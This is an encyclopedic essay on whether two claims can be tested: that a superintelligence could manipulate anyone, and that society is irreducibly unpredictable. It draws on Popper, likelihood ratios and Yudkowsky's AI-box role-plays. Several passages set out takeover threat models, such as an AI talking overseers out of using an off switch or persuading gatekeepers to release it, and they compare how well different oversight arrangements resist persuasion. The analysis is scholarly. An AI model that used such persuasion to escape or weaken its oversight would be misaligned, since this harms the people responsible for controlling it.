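# Unfalsifiability charges in debates over superhuman social manipulation

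## The two claims and what "unfalsifiable" means

Superhuman social manipulation is the hypothetical ability of an AI system to control what people and institutions do far more reliably than any human persuader can. People disagree about whether such an ability is possible, and each side complains that no evidence could count against the other's view.

The economist Bryan Caplan holds a stark version of the sceptical position. He is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because he thinks words lack that sort of power over people. The usual reply is that a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) may have methods that humans cannot imagine. Caplan's sense of what words can do comes from words that humans have chosen, and it may be a poor guide to the words something much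 cleverer would choose. The sceptic then asks what evidence could count against this reply. If a very capable AI tries and fails, defenders of the reply can say that a more capable one would have succeeded, and people cannot look for a method they cannot describe. Ten words is an extreme case, but arguments over milder grades of persuasion, down to that of a good salesman, tend to follow the same pattern.

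The manipulation claim is that a superintelligence could get any person, group or institution to do what it wants. The unpredictability claim is that no intelligence, however great, could forecast or steer societies much better than skilled humans do. Forecasting means saying what will happen, while steering means intervening, often repeatedly, to bring about a chosen social outcome. The two claims seem to contradict each other, since an AI that could move any institution at will would be steering society far better than any human. But both could easily be false. A superintelligence might steer society much better than any government or advertiser in history and still fail to influence many stubborn people, so an argument against one claim is not automatically an argument for the other.

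The claims matter because of their role in arguments about AI takeover. An AI that runs on servers has no body, and people control the power supply, the laboratories and the armies. If the manipulation claim is true, a human overseer with an off switch is a weak safeguard, because the AI can persuade the overseer not to use it. Institutions would offer little more resistance. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI companies with a superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape.

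If the unpredictability claim is true, however, a takeover plan with many social steps would go wrong for an AI about as often as for human conspirators. The best-known view of this kind comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* repeats a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reason that humans already perform close to the irreducible error, the error that would remain for the best possible predictor. Their prediction is similar to the unpredictability claim but narrower, since that claim covers every intelligence and every kind of steering.

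Each camp has been accused of holding an unfalsifiable view. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made the charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about the systems that come before them. They were criticizing a theory about what AIs will want, but the objection easily applies to the manipulation claim too, because that claim is also about machines that do not exist yet.

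The AI Futures Project makes a similar complaint in the other direction, without using the word. It argues that someone looking for the ceiling on human forecasting would have put it at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters (people whose record puts them among the most accurate forecasters of world events) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020. If the ceiling is always set at the current best performance, a new record only moves it. Narayanan and Kapoor have also given their critics material by writing, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that their thesis strikes many readers as "almost tautological" and that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it. This is less evasive than it sounds, because their framework predicts that AI will change society slowly even if the technology improves fast. The evidence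 against it would therefore have to be rapid social change, not just an impressive new model.

### Popper's criterion

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, where he did social work alongside the psychologist Alfred Adler. He once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler, who had not seen the child, immediately explained the case using the theory. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience. Popper suspected that the earlier cases were no sounder than this one, because Adler had interpreted each of them in light of the theory and then counted it as support.

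Popper illustrated the problem with two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men suffer from feelings of inferiority. The first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory explains the first man by repression and the second by sublimation. Popper came to think that this ability to explain opposite behaviors, which admirers took as a strength, was a weakness. He contrasted it with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars close to the sun in the sky should appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and comparing the picture with one taken at night. If the 1919 eclipse expedition had found no shift, that would have been strong evidence against the theory.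 Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that the more it rules out, the better it is.

Popper defined falsifiability in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. A falsifiable theory divides all conceivable statements of particular fact, true and false alike, into two non-empty groups: those that contradict the theory, which Popper called its potential falsifiers, and those it permits. A theory is falsifiable if and only if it has at least one potential falsifier. Nobody needs to have made the contradicting observation, or to have the equipment to make it.

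Falsifying a theory takes more than showing that it is falsifiable. Popper required a reproducible effect that contradicts the theory, because a few stray reports prove little. Even for a claim about chatbots, an anecdote about one that failed to change somebody's mind would not meet this standard, but a failure that different researchers could reproduce would.

Popper also saw that a determined defender can rescue almost any theory by adding an ad hoc assumption, adjusting a definition, or questioning the reliability of the experimenter or the competence of the theorist who derived the awkward prediction. For example, when an AI fails to persuade someone, the defender can say that it was not a real superintelligence. When an AI beats the best human forecasters, a defender of the unpredictability claim can say that the questions were unusually easy. Either reply might be correct, which makes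 the habit hard to police. Popper's rule was to accept a new assumption only if it makes the theory more exposed to refutation. The rule allows "the questions were easy" if the defender also predicts that the AI's lead will vanish on harder questions, and names those questions.

People who call a theory unfalsifiable often overlook Popper's concession in *Falsifiability* that nobody can tell from the logical form of a system of statements whether it is refutable. That depends on how its supporters treat it. Popper's example in *Conjectures and Refutations* was Marx's theory of history. Some early versions made testable predictions, but when these failed, followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. On Popper's account, this made a falsifiable theory unfalsifiable.

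### Three complaints under one word

In debates about AI, "unfalsifiable" can mean at least three things: that no observation could refute the claim, that nobody can make such an observation today, or that the person who holds the claim will not say what would refute it. People switch between these meanings, and each calls for a different answer.

Only the complaint that no observation could refute the claim is Popper's own. It applies to statements that are true by definition and to theories, like Adler's, that accommodate any behaviour. Both claims in this dispute can become unfalsifiable in this sense. If "superintelligence" comes to mean an AI clever enough to manipulate anyone, the manipulation claim is true by definition and has no empirical content. The unpredictability claim has the same problem if "irreducible error" comes to mean whatever error the best forecasters currently make.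 Defining both terms without reference to the disputed outcome avoids this.

A claim that nobody can test today can still be falsifiable. Read in the ordinary way, the manipulation claim would be refuted if a superintelligence wanted a particular person to do a particular thing, tried everything open to it, and failed. Nobody can run that test now because nobody has a superintelligence. Sound theories have been in a similar position. Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, implies that any two objects in a room attract each other, but no one measured that attraction in a laboratory until Henry Cavendish did in 1798. Until then, the law was falsifiable on this point even though nobody could do the experiment. Popper accepted such limits. He granted that the instruments of 1919 could not establish the result of the eclipse test with complete certainty, but he still counted Einstein's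 theory as falsifiable because a refutation was clearly possible.

The complaint that someone will not say what evidence would count against a claim is about that person, since someone else could hold the same claim and be willing to say. Popper thought that the criteria of refutation must be laid down beforehand, and he asked whether psychoanalysts had ever discussed which responses from a patient would refute psychoanalysis itself rather than a single diagnosis. Much of Barnett and colleagues' case is a complaint of this type. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares neither anticipated today's language models nor predicted how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and then argued that their theories had been compatible with the new evidence all along. Whether that is fair depends on what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before the evidence came in, not on the logical form of their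 theory.

The AI Futures Project makes a complaint of this kind against Narayanan and Kapoor, who declined to commit to a date by which AI might transform the world. They reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 are meaningful only to people who already accept the rival worldview. That is a reason not to write scenarios, but it leaves outsiders with less to check. However, they also plan to turn their benchmarking project for AI agents into an early warning system that detects when agents cross certain capability thresholds, and they accept that such crossings would put their views about the barriers to AI's effects under much more acute stress. Their prediction about forecasting and persuasion also rules out some outcomes, so critics can argue that events have contradicted it. One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that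 it is among the empirical predictions that events have already falsified or soon will.

### Why unfalsifiable does not mean false

Popper's falsifiability criterion in *Conjectures and Refutations* separates empirical science from everything else. He said plainly that it was not a test of truth, so the fact that nothing could refute a claim does not make the claim probably wrong. He thought that a pseudoscientific claim may turn out to be true, and that nearly all scientific theories began as myths that nobody could test at the time.

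For example, as the universe expands, distant galaxies will eventually recede beyond the reach of any telescope, and our group of galaxies will probably merge into one. Astronomers living a hundred billion years from now would see only that one galaxy. If one of them proposed that billions of others exist, they would be right, but no one could find any evidence for it.

Inferring that a claim is probably false because it is untestable also has a logical problem. If no observation bears on a claim, none bears on its denial either, so we would have to judge both probably false, even though one of them must be true.

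Popper's strict notion of refutation is asymmetric, which adds to the confusion. A single black swan refutes the universal claim "all swans are white", but no finite search can refute "somewhere there is a swan that is not white", which a single sighting would prove. It is therefore convenient to state one's own view as a universal claim and demand that the other side produce a counterexample. A sceptic about manipulation can say that nobody has exhibited an irresistible message, so everyone should assume that there is none. A believer can reverse the demand by saying that something would have to stop a superintelligence from manipulating everyone, such as a limit on how much it can learn about a person through conversation. Nobody has demonstrated a limit that would hold against every method, the believer can say, so everyone should assume that there is none. Both arguments place the whole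 burden of proof on one hypothesis without giving a reason for exempting its rival.

The debate about forecasting shows how to resolve this. The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. That is a fair objection to anyone who puts the limit there by default, but it doesn't justify placing the limit far above the human level, and the group says that the room for improvement in forecasting may be small. A 2026 essay, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, starts from two points that both sides should grant. The limit is at least slightly above current performance, if only because the best forecasters have bad days, and it is below perfection, because some events are unpredictable even in principle. The remaining disagreement is about where the limit lies between those bounds, and neither side can assume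 its answer is correct by default.

None of this justifies confidence in claims that are hard to check. We should be wary when someone is nearly certain of a claim that nobody can test, because the certainty must have come from something other than testing. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. One can imagine many sinister motives for sharing food, including a plot to poison everyone, but without specific evidence such a plot is implausible. By the same standard, someone who is 95% sure that a superintelligence could manipulate anyone should explain where that figure comes from.

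Someone who is 95% sure that an AI could not do this also needs reasons. Caplan has good reason to be confident about ten words, because people have talked to each other for a very long time without any known case of the claimed effect. That experience is a poorer guide to what an AI could achieve over months of daily conversation with someone who trusts it, because no human persuader has had comparable skill and worked on millions of people at once. Doubting the manipulation claim is also different from knowing that it is false, and the AI Futures Project, citing the early weeks of COVID-19, warns against acting as if a highly uncertain danger were certainly absent.

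### The likelihood ratio

Falsifiability is a yes-or-no test, and little of the evidence about persuasion and social forecasting gives a yes-or-no answer. The philosopher of science John Norton objects, in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, that the criterion replaces rich and complicated relations of evidential support with one easy test. A 2015 blog post, *gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation*, points out that social scientists have always theorised without sharp confirmation or falsification, and that unfalsifiable theories such as rational choice theory have been central to their understanding of the social world.

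A more useful measure for this dispute is the likelihood ratio: how probable a finding is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Where two rival claims are in competition, the second figure is the probability of the finding under the rival. The ratio tells a reader how far to move, by a simple rule:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

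As an example with invented numbers, suppose that exactly one of two claims, A and B, is true, and that a reader thinks them equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. An experiment then produces a finding that had a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.6 if B is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%. A predicted the finding, but the reader's probability for A rises only from 50% to 60%, because B predicted it fairly well too.

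Suppose the experiment had come out the other way. That result had a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.4 under B, a ratio of 0.25, so the reader's probability for A would fall from 50% to 20%. A's prediction was riskier, so its failure would have been more informative than its success. This puts numbers on Popper's point about risky predictions. Refutation is the limiting case, in which the observed result has zero probability under a claim.

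The result also depends on the reader's starting point. A reader who initially gave A only a 1% chance would end up at about 1.5% after the same favourable finding. Two people can therefore accept the same experiment, agree on how strongly it supports A, and still disagree almost as much as before. Five independent findings with a ratio of 1.5 each would bring the undecided reader to about 88%, but studies that share a design flaw are not independent and together provide much weaker evidence.

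The three complaints affect this calculation differently. If no observation could count for or against a claim, every finding has a ratio of 1 and the odds never change. If the decisive test can't be run, findings with very large or very small ratios are unavailable, but weaker ones may still be worth collecting. If someone will not say what would count as evidence, nobody can supply a probability like the 0.9, so the calculation cannot start.

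The same measure applies to a passage, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, in which Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the friendly manner of today's chatbots. They argue that developers trained the systems until they talked that way, so we should expect friendly talk whatever the systems are like inside. This amounts to saying that the ratio is close to 1. The ratio for the cookies is also close to 1, since a poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring them. The plot is implausible because colleagues are rarely poisoners. Much of the quarrel between Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics is therefore about what probability to start from, and the charge of unfalsifiability does not settle that.

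The ratio is still difficult to apply to the manipulation claim because the claim could be false in many different ways. Suppose an AI turns out to be moderately better than expert human persuaders at changing people's minds in conversation. Someone who thinks humans are already at the limit of persuasion would not have expected this, so the finding favours the manipulation claim over that view. But someone who thinks AI will become a very good persuader that plenty of people will still resist would have expected the finding just as strongly as a believer in the manipulation claim. The ratio between those two views is about 1, so the finding gives almost no reason to prefer either.

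## Can the claim that a superintelligence could manipulate anyone be tested?

In full, the manipulation claim is that for every target (a person, group or institution), and for anything the AI might want that target to do, some strategy would work, and a sufficiently intelligent agent could find it. Its core has this form:

for every target t, there is some strategy s such that s works on t

The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), called statements of this form "all-and-some" statements. They are unusually hard to test because they combine two problems. As with the swans, no finite search can verify an "all" statement about an open-ended class or refute a "some" statement that doesn't specify where to look.

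Watkins borrowed an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel, the claim that every substance is soluble in some solvent. Chemists can't prove this by dissolving things, because there are always more substances to try. They can't refute it either, because they may still find a solvent for a substance that nothing has dissolved so far. Similarly, an AI that talked a thousand people into something wouldn't prove the manipulation claim, because the next person might refuse, and a thousand failures with one person wouldn't refute it, because the next attempt might succeed.

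Watkins compared such statements to the claim that a house is haunted. A visitor who hears rustling and sees a moving shape has found some support for the claim, but a quiet night doesn't refute it, since ghosts are often invisible. *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics* (Watkins, 1958) argues that doctrines of this kind fit every finite set of observations but are still factual, because some testable theories contradict them. An online synopsis of that paper (Banno, 2020) gives the example of conservation laws, under which every local loss of energy is matched by a gain somewhere else. Similarly, no single failed attempt could refute the manipulation claim, but a well-tested theory that put a limit on persuasion would contradict it.

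Hempel (1958) was not convinced that Watkins had found a class of factual statements that are not empirical. He had earlier counted the claim about solvents as empirical because observations could confirm or disconfirm it. A likelihood ratio can express that idea, because a failed search can be evidence against a claim without refuting it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much of the territory the search covered. In Watkins's illustration, a mermaid lives somewhere in a region. A search of the whole region will find her, and a search of a random tenth has one chance in ten. If the search stays the same size while the region grows without limit, the chance falls toward zero.

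The number of possible ten-word sequences is finite, but far too large to test Caplan's claim by trying them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, sequences. If all eight billion people on Earth each tried a new one every second, they would need about 4 × 10²² years to finish. Long experience of human conversation is good evidence that sequences with the power Caplan denies are very rare, but weak evidence that none exist.

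The phrase "sufficiently intelligent" makes the claim harder to refute because it means only that some level of intelligence would be enough. If an AI failed, a defender could always say that a more intelligent one would have succeeded. Defining superintelligence by its performance on cognitive tasks in general rules out this reply, though defenders could still say that the AI had not tried every strategy.

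### Making the claim testable

Watkins also explained how to make an all-and-some statement testable. "Everybody has a mother" is testable because we know where to look. We can trace a person's life back to birth and see whether an umbilical cord joined them to anyone. "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" doesn't specify where to look, so a lonely life doesn't refute it. He made the same point about a man looking for a cure for a disease. Years of failure cannot refute the statement that a cure exists, but they can refute the statement that three years of hard research would find one.

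A claim about manipulation can similarly be made testable by specifying the target, the channel, the time, the information the AI has, and the success rate. For example, a testable version of the loose claim that an AI could talk anyone out of their money might be that an AI can get at least 90% of adults to hand over $50 within a two-hour text conversation. The adults would have just received the money, be free to keep it, and know that they are talking to an AI that is trying to get it. The AI would have no information about them except what they type.

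Suppose the rival view puts the success rate at 50%, and researchers test 20 people. If 18 of them hand over the money, the probability of that result is about 0.285 if the true rate is 90% and about 0.00018 if it is 50%, a likelihood ratio of about 1,570 to 1 in favour of the 90% claim. If only 12 do, the probabilities are about 0.00036 and 0.12, a ratio of about 340 to 1 in favour of the 50% claim. Twenty people are enough to separate these two views, but not to separate 90% from 85%.

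Changing any of the terms produces a different claim. If an AI fails to manipulate someone in two hours of text conversation, that is little evidence about what would happen after six months of daily conversation with an AI that had read all of the person's messages. A defender can fairly point this out, but the claim stays testable only if they specify the new terms before the next trial starts.

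The test also measures only the AI that took part in it. To use results from weaker systems as evidence about superintelligence, the claim's defender has to say how the success rate should change as AI improves. For example, they might predict that each new generation will succeed with at least a fifth of the people who resisted the one before. If three successive generations made no progress with those people, the prediction would fail. Researchers have measured AI persuasion many times, mostly with much milder requests than this one, but few people on either side have committed to such a forecast.

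### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky tried something like a test in 2002. An AI box is an isolated computer that lets an AI communicate with the outside world only through a narrow channel, such as text on a screen. Some people thought a box would make even a superintelligence safe, because the human gatekeeper could always refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky invited people who held this view to play the gatekeeper while he played the AI.

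The two players talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could win a small sum of money by saying no until the time was up. Letting the AI out had to be a deliberate decision, so Yudkowsky could not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words. He also could not offer any real-world payment. Both gatekeepers in 2002 let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums, won one and lost two, and then stopped. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so the public knows only the results.

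If the reports are accurate, they refute the sceptical claim that a person who is sure of being able to refuse will always do so. At least three people who played the gatekeeper each gave in within an evening to a human who used only text. The games show little else. Three wins out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if the players had been a random sample, and they were volunteers from a small circle.

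The secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. Outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to something that would also work in a real laboratory or only in a game. Releasing an imaginary AI harms nobody, and a player might do it to make other people take the danger seriously. Some readers have said that without transcripts they can't rule out a secret payment. One possible defence of the secrecy is that people who read the winning conversation would say with hindsight that it would never have worked on them. An independent referee could make a test credible without publishing the conversations, by choosing the gatekeepers, fixing the number of games in advance and confirming the results.

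The gatekeepers also knew that they were talking to Yudkowsky and not guarding a real AI. Critics point out that many intelligent prisoners talk to their guards every day and rarely talk their way out. But guards have colleagues and procedures, and no prisoner is a superintelligence. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could manipulate anyone would expect a skilled human to win some of these games and lose others. So would someone who thinks many people could resist any AI. The results are about equally likely under both views, which is a good reason why the games have changed few minds.

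### The charge in three premises

The charge that the manipulation claim is unfalsifiable has three premises: the claim has no stated limit, its defenders blame every failed manipulation on too little intelligence, and a claim shielded from counterevidence in this way deserves little credence. Barnett and colleagues make a broader version of the charge against Yudkowsky and Soares and compare their method to theology. They object to elaborate theories about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings" that rest on long chains of reasoning, with few precise definitions and no observations.

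As people usually state it, the claim that a superintelligence could manipulate anyone has no stated limit. This isn't a fault by Popper's standards, because a claim without exceptions rules out more than a claim with many. It becomes a problem only when the effort and intelligence available are also unlimited, because a defender of the claim can then answer any failed attempt by saying that more of either would have worked.

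The premise is also unfair to some defenders, such as Yudkowsky, who rejects the idea that superintelligence is magic. He argues that no superintelligence could travel between galaxies much faster than light, partly because physics rules it out and partly because aliens would otherwise probably have filled the universe before humans evolved. He doesn't think there is comparable evidence for a limit on manipulation.

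Yudkowsky's argument for the manipulation claim comes from computer security. Security researchers look for any input that puts a program into a state its designers did not intend. For some programs, mathematicians can prove that certain states cannot be reached. Nobody can prove anything like that about a human mind. Even a very modest guarantee, such as that a person will never accept a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, is obviously false of everyone. Yudkowsky concludes that an intelligence that understood the brain far better than we do would find a way to get what it wanted.

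He supports this with cases where a channel carried much more information than an outsider would expect. For example, researchers recovered a secret 378-bit key from a phone by filming the power light on speakers plugged into the same USB hub, which most people would have called impossible. Such cases are a good reason to distrust first impressions of what is impossible, but they are a selected sample, since nobody compiles lists of clever attacks that failed. Security researchers can also practise on as many identical devices as they like and reset them after each failure. An AI that talks to millions of people can learn a lot about people in general, but it cannot reset an individual who has become suspicious.

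This argument also supports a weaker claim than the manipulation claim. Yudkowsky asks whether a superintelligence would really look at a human brain and conclude that it could not get the person to do *anything* useful. He expects the answer to be no, which seems right. But the manipulation claim is that the AI could get the person to do whatever it wanted. A gatekeeper might tell the AI a great deal about the laboratory and still never open the box.

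The premise about blaming failure on too little intelligence is stronger. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the standard response to the suggestion that people could just turn a dangerous AI off. The response is that the AI is smarter than you, so it will already have thought of anything you can think of. Other writers credit Aaronson with calling this kind of reply a "fully general counterargument". The reply works equally well against every safeguard, good or bad, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

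A fully general argument can still be correct. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster will lose, whatever opening they choose. But we know this because we can calculate how often weaker players win from the records of millions of games. Nobody has such records for persuasion by minds much cleverer than ours. Aaronson thinks progress in any science requires either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, and he kept his distance from AI alignment for years because he thought it had neither. By 2022 he thought this had changed, because researchers could experiment on systems such as GPT-3.

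A defender who blames a failure on too little intelligence may well be right, because today's systems are not superintelligent and the manipulation claim doesn't imply that they should succeed. But if the defender counts these systems' successes as support for the claim, the failures have to count against it. Anyone who cites Yudkowsky's three wins should therefore count his two losses as well. The argument that successful manipulation would leave no trace protects the claim in a different way and needs a separate reply.

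The remaining premise is that an untestable claim deserves little credence. Popper and Watkins both rejected the inference from "untestable" to "false". Watkins thought people could hold reasonable opinions about untestable matters, though he considered such opinions less reliable than well-tested scientific theories. In reply to Barnett and colleagues, one reader similarly argued that some dangerous behaviour will not appear until AI systems are very capable, and that if an argument logically implies a future risk, the present lack of empirical evidence doesn't rebut it. This is logically correct, but the conclusion is only as probable as the premises, and the premise that a superintelligence would understand people well enough to control any of them needs its own evidence.

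Even if superintelligent persuasion turns out to be extremely good, the literal claim is very probably false because it covers everyone. This objection doesn't depend on whether the claim is falsifiable. Suppose a superintelligence had a 99.9% chance of succeeding with each person it tried, and that these chances were independent. The probability that it would succeed with all of 1,000 people would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 people it would be about 0.005%. The chances would not really be independent, since a method that works on one person probably works on others, but a single exception among eight billion people, such as someone in a coma, would still make the claim false.

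### Levels of persuasion

Asking how persuasive an AI could become is more useful than asking whether it could manipulate anyone. A scale published online in 2026 divides persuasive ability into levels, so that people can state the highest level they consider possible.

| Level | What the AI could do | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a good salesman | Hardly any, since AI seems to have reached this level |
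| Ordinary human | Match a good salesman or someone close to you | An AI has no money, status or shared experiences of its own to offer |
| Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history and change what people devote their lives to | Those leaders may have owed their success to circumstances |
| Charismatic leader at scale | Do the same with huge numbers of people, adapting to each one | Adapting to each individual may add little to adapting to a hundred or so types |
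| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Human hypnosis seems to require a willing subject |
| Arbitrary behavioural control | Make a person do anything their body is capable of | Brains may be too chaotic to predict, or too hard to observe |

The ladder's author would be surprised if any level above the charismatic leader at scale were possible. Caplan's ten words belong near the top of the ladder, and so does the manipulation claim, since getting anyone to do anything amounts to arbitrary control, whatever the method. Much of the evidence that defenders offer, such as the careers of cult leaders and dictators, belongs in the middle. Evidence for one level does not automatically support the next. For example, someone who can sell a car to a person who wants one isn't necessarily close to being able to sell one to a person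 who doesn't.

The author's general argument against the higher levels is that an AI can only act on the information it receives and through the channels it has. If these are narrow enough, no amount of intelligence will help. The author compares such an AI to a chess program that has to play with half its pieces and loses to a mediocre human. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how hard it is to guess where the limit lies. Chess programs can now start without a queen and still beat many competent amateurs, which would have seemed absurd a few decades ago.

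A small calculation shows that such limits can exist. Suppose that people come in 1,000 equally common types, that each type responds to exactly one message, and that no two types respond to the same one. An AI can ask five yes-or-no questions before it sends its message. Five answers can come out in at most 2⁵ = 32 ways, which gives the AI only enough information to choose between 32 messages. Even a perfect intelligence would therefore succeed with at most 32 people in 1,000, or 3.2%.

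Real conversations are much less restrictive than the example. People answer in whole sentences, which carry far more information than a yes or no, and most messages that persuade one sort of person will persuade others too. Even ten yes-or-no questions would remove the limit in the example, since they allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of answers. The argument therefore proves that limits exist for some channels, but it does not show that ordinary conversation is one of them. It is still valuable because it is the kind of theory Watkins had in mind, one that researchers can test and that contradicts an all-and-some claim. They could test it by varying how much time and information the same AI has and measuring how much its success rate changes. If the success rate stopped rising long before the AI ran out of things to learn about a person, something other than information would be setting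 the limit.

Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, takes a similar view of intelligence in general. He expects that even a misaligned AI with goals of its own would need a stable power supply, robust connections to the physical world and probably human allies before it posed much of an existential threat. An AI that could persuade people to become its allies might get the power supply and physical connections from them.

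### Weaker claims, and whether they are a retreat

Many arguments about AI risk do not depend on the strongest claims about manipulation. A 2026 essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, considers AIs that outperform humans at every remote job and make AI research a hundred times faster. It argues that, if nobody takes precautions, these AIs could persuade most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as wrongly turning against an adviser they have trusted for years. It says the AIs probably could not convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably would not need to. The argument depends less on the AIs' eloquence than on their position. By then, politicians would rely on them for most of their work and usually get excellent advice, so they would have good reasons to believe what the AIs told them.

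A related argument is that an AI would already be dangerous if it could match a charismatic leader, or guide a human who could, because several people in history gained control of large countries starting with little more than their own abilities. Critics reply that these leaders needed the right circumstances and that societies push back against anyone who tries to seize power. Defenders answer that an AI could wait for its opportunity and back many candidates at once.

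How persuasive an AI needs to be also depends on how people arrange their safeguards. Suppose ten people oversee an AI, and it has a 20% chance of persuading each of them to release it, independently of the others. If any of the ten could release it alone, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten had to agree, the chance would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. An AI well below the top of the ladder could defeat the first arrangement, while even a very persuasive one would struggle with the second. In practice the overseers would influence each other. Someone the AI had won over might help persuade the rest, and someone who refused might report the attempt and get the AI shut down.

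Critics may see the move to weaker claims as a retreat. It would be one if people defended "slightly crazy" when asked for evidence but returned to "anyone, anything" when drawing conclusions. The suspicion has some logical basis, because a weaker claim rules out fewer observations. A single refusal would refute "everyone would comply" but not "most people would comply".

But the weaker claims can be much easier to test, because they are about outcomes that researchers could measure before a superintelligence exists. The essay on misaligned AIs limits its claim to a level of capability, to most people, and to cases where no precautions are taken. It also says what would weaken its conclusion, such as competing AIs that were willing and able to expose each other's lies. It doesn't define "slightly crazy" or set a time limit, so someone would have to specify both before running a test. This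 is still an honest refinement, since the essay openly gives up the stronger claim.

Anyone who moves to the weaker claim can still argue that a single overseer with an off switch is a poor safeguard, but not that every safeguard involving humans is bound to fail, because that conclusion depends on the stronger claim.

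## Can the claim that society is irreducibly unpredictable be tested?

The unpredictability claim has a simpler logical form than the manipulation claim. It is a universal negative:

there is no intelligence a such that a could forecast or steer societies much better than skilled humans do

A single counterexample would refute the claim that society is irreducibly unpredictable. If an AI repeatedly forecast wars, elections and recessions far more accurately than the best human teams, the claim would be false. An AI that reliably steered societies would also refute it, even if it never published a forecast. The claim is therefore falsifiable in Popper's sense, as long as its supporters specify how much better than the best human teams an AI would have to perform.

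Supporting the claim is harder, because nobody can examine every possible intelligence. Its supporters have to argue from the predictors that have failed so far or give a general reason why every predictor must fail. The failure of a weak predictor is poor evidence, because people who think society is fairly predictable also expect weak predictors to fail. The case for the claim therefore depends heavily on the general reasons.

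### Why society might be unpredictable

One reason society might be irreducibly unpredictable is that social outcomes are partly random. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) contrast the roll of a die with the return of a comet. Better data and theories can keep improving the forecast for the comet, but even a perfect forecaster can only give each number on a fair die one chance in six. If the success of a book or a politician is more like the die, better data and models will eventually stop improving forecasts. Chaos, in which tiny unmeasured differences grow until they ruin a forecast, would have much the same effect. But neither randomness nor chaos shows that humans are already close to that limit.

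People also react to forecasts about themselves. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Marx, who predicted that capitalism would collapse. Capitalists could read Marx and change their practices to prevent a revolution, so on this account Marx helped to defeat his prediction by publishing it.

People's reactions make some public forecasts impossible to get right, but not all of them. Suppose that 900 cars would use a road if nobody published a forecast, and that one driver stays at home for every two cars in the published forecast. A forecast of 900 would bring only 450 cars. A forecaster who understood the reaction would publish 600, which would keep 300 drivers at home and so be correct. But if a government will attack when newspapers say it won't, and hold off when they say it will, any yes-or-no forecast they print will be wrong.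 Even then, someone who kept their forecast private could be right. Reactions therefore limit what a forecaster can announce more than what a forecaster can know. An AI could keep its forecasts secret, though people might still react to what it did with them.

Popper offered a more ambitious argument, which would rule out a great deal of social prediction on logical grounds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he attacked "historicism", his name for theories that claim to predict the course of history by discovering its laws. He summarised the argument in the preface of 1957:

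1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore, historicism has a misconceived aim, and it collapses.

McDonough uses Thomas Malthus to illustrate the step from knowledge to history. Malthus predicted mass starvation based on the resources and population trends of his day, but he could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and controlling population.

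The second step is the important one. Popper thought it almost self-evident, since we cannot know today what we will only know tomorrow. He admitted that this was not a proof but said he had a formal one. According to the passage quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, the proof shows that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* connects the argument with his belief that earlier conditions and the laws of nature do not completely determine the future.

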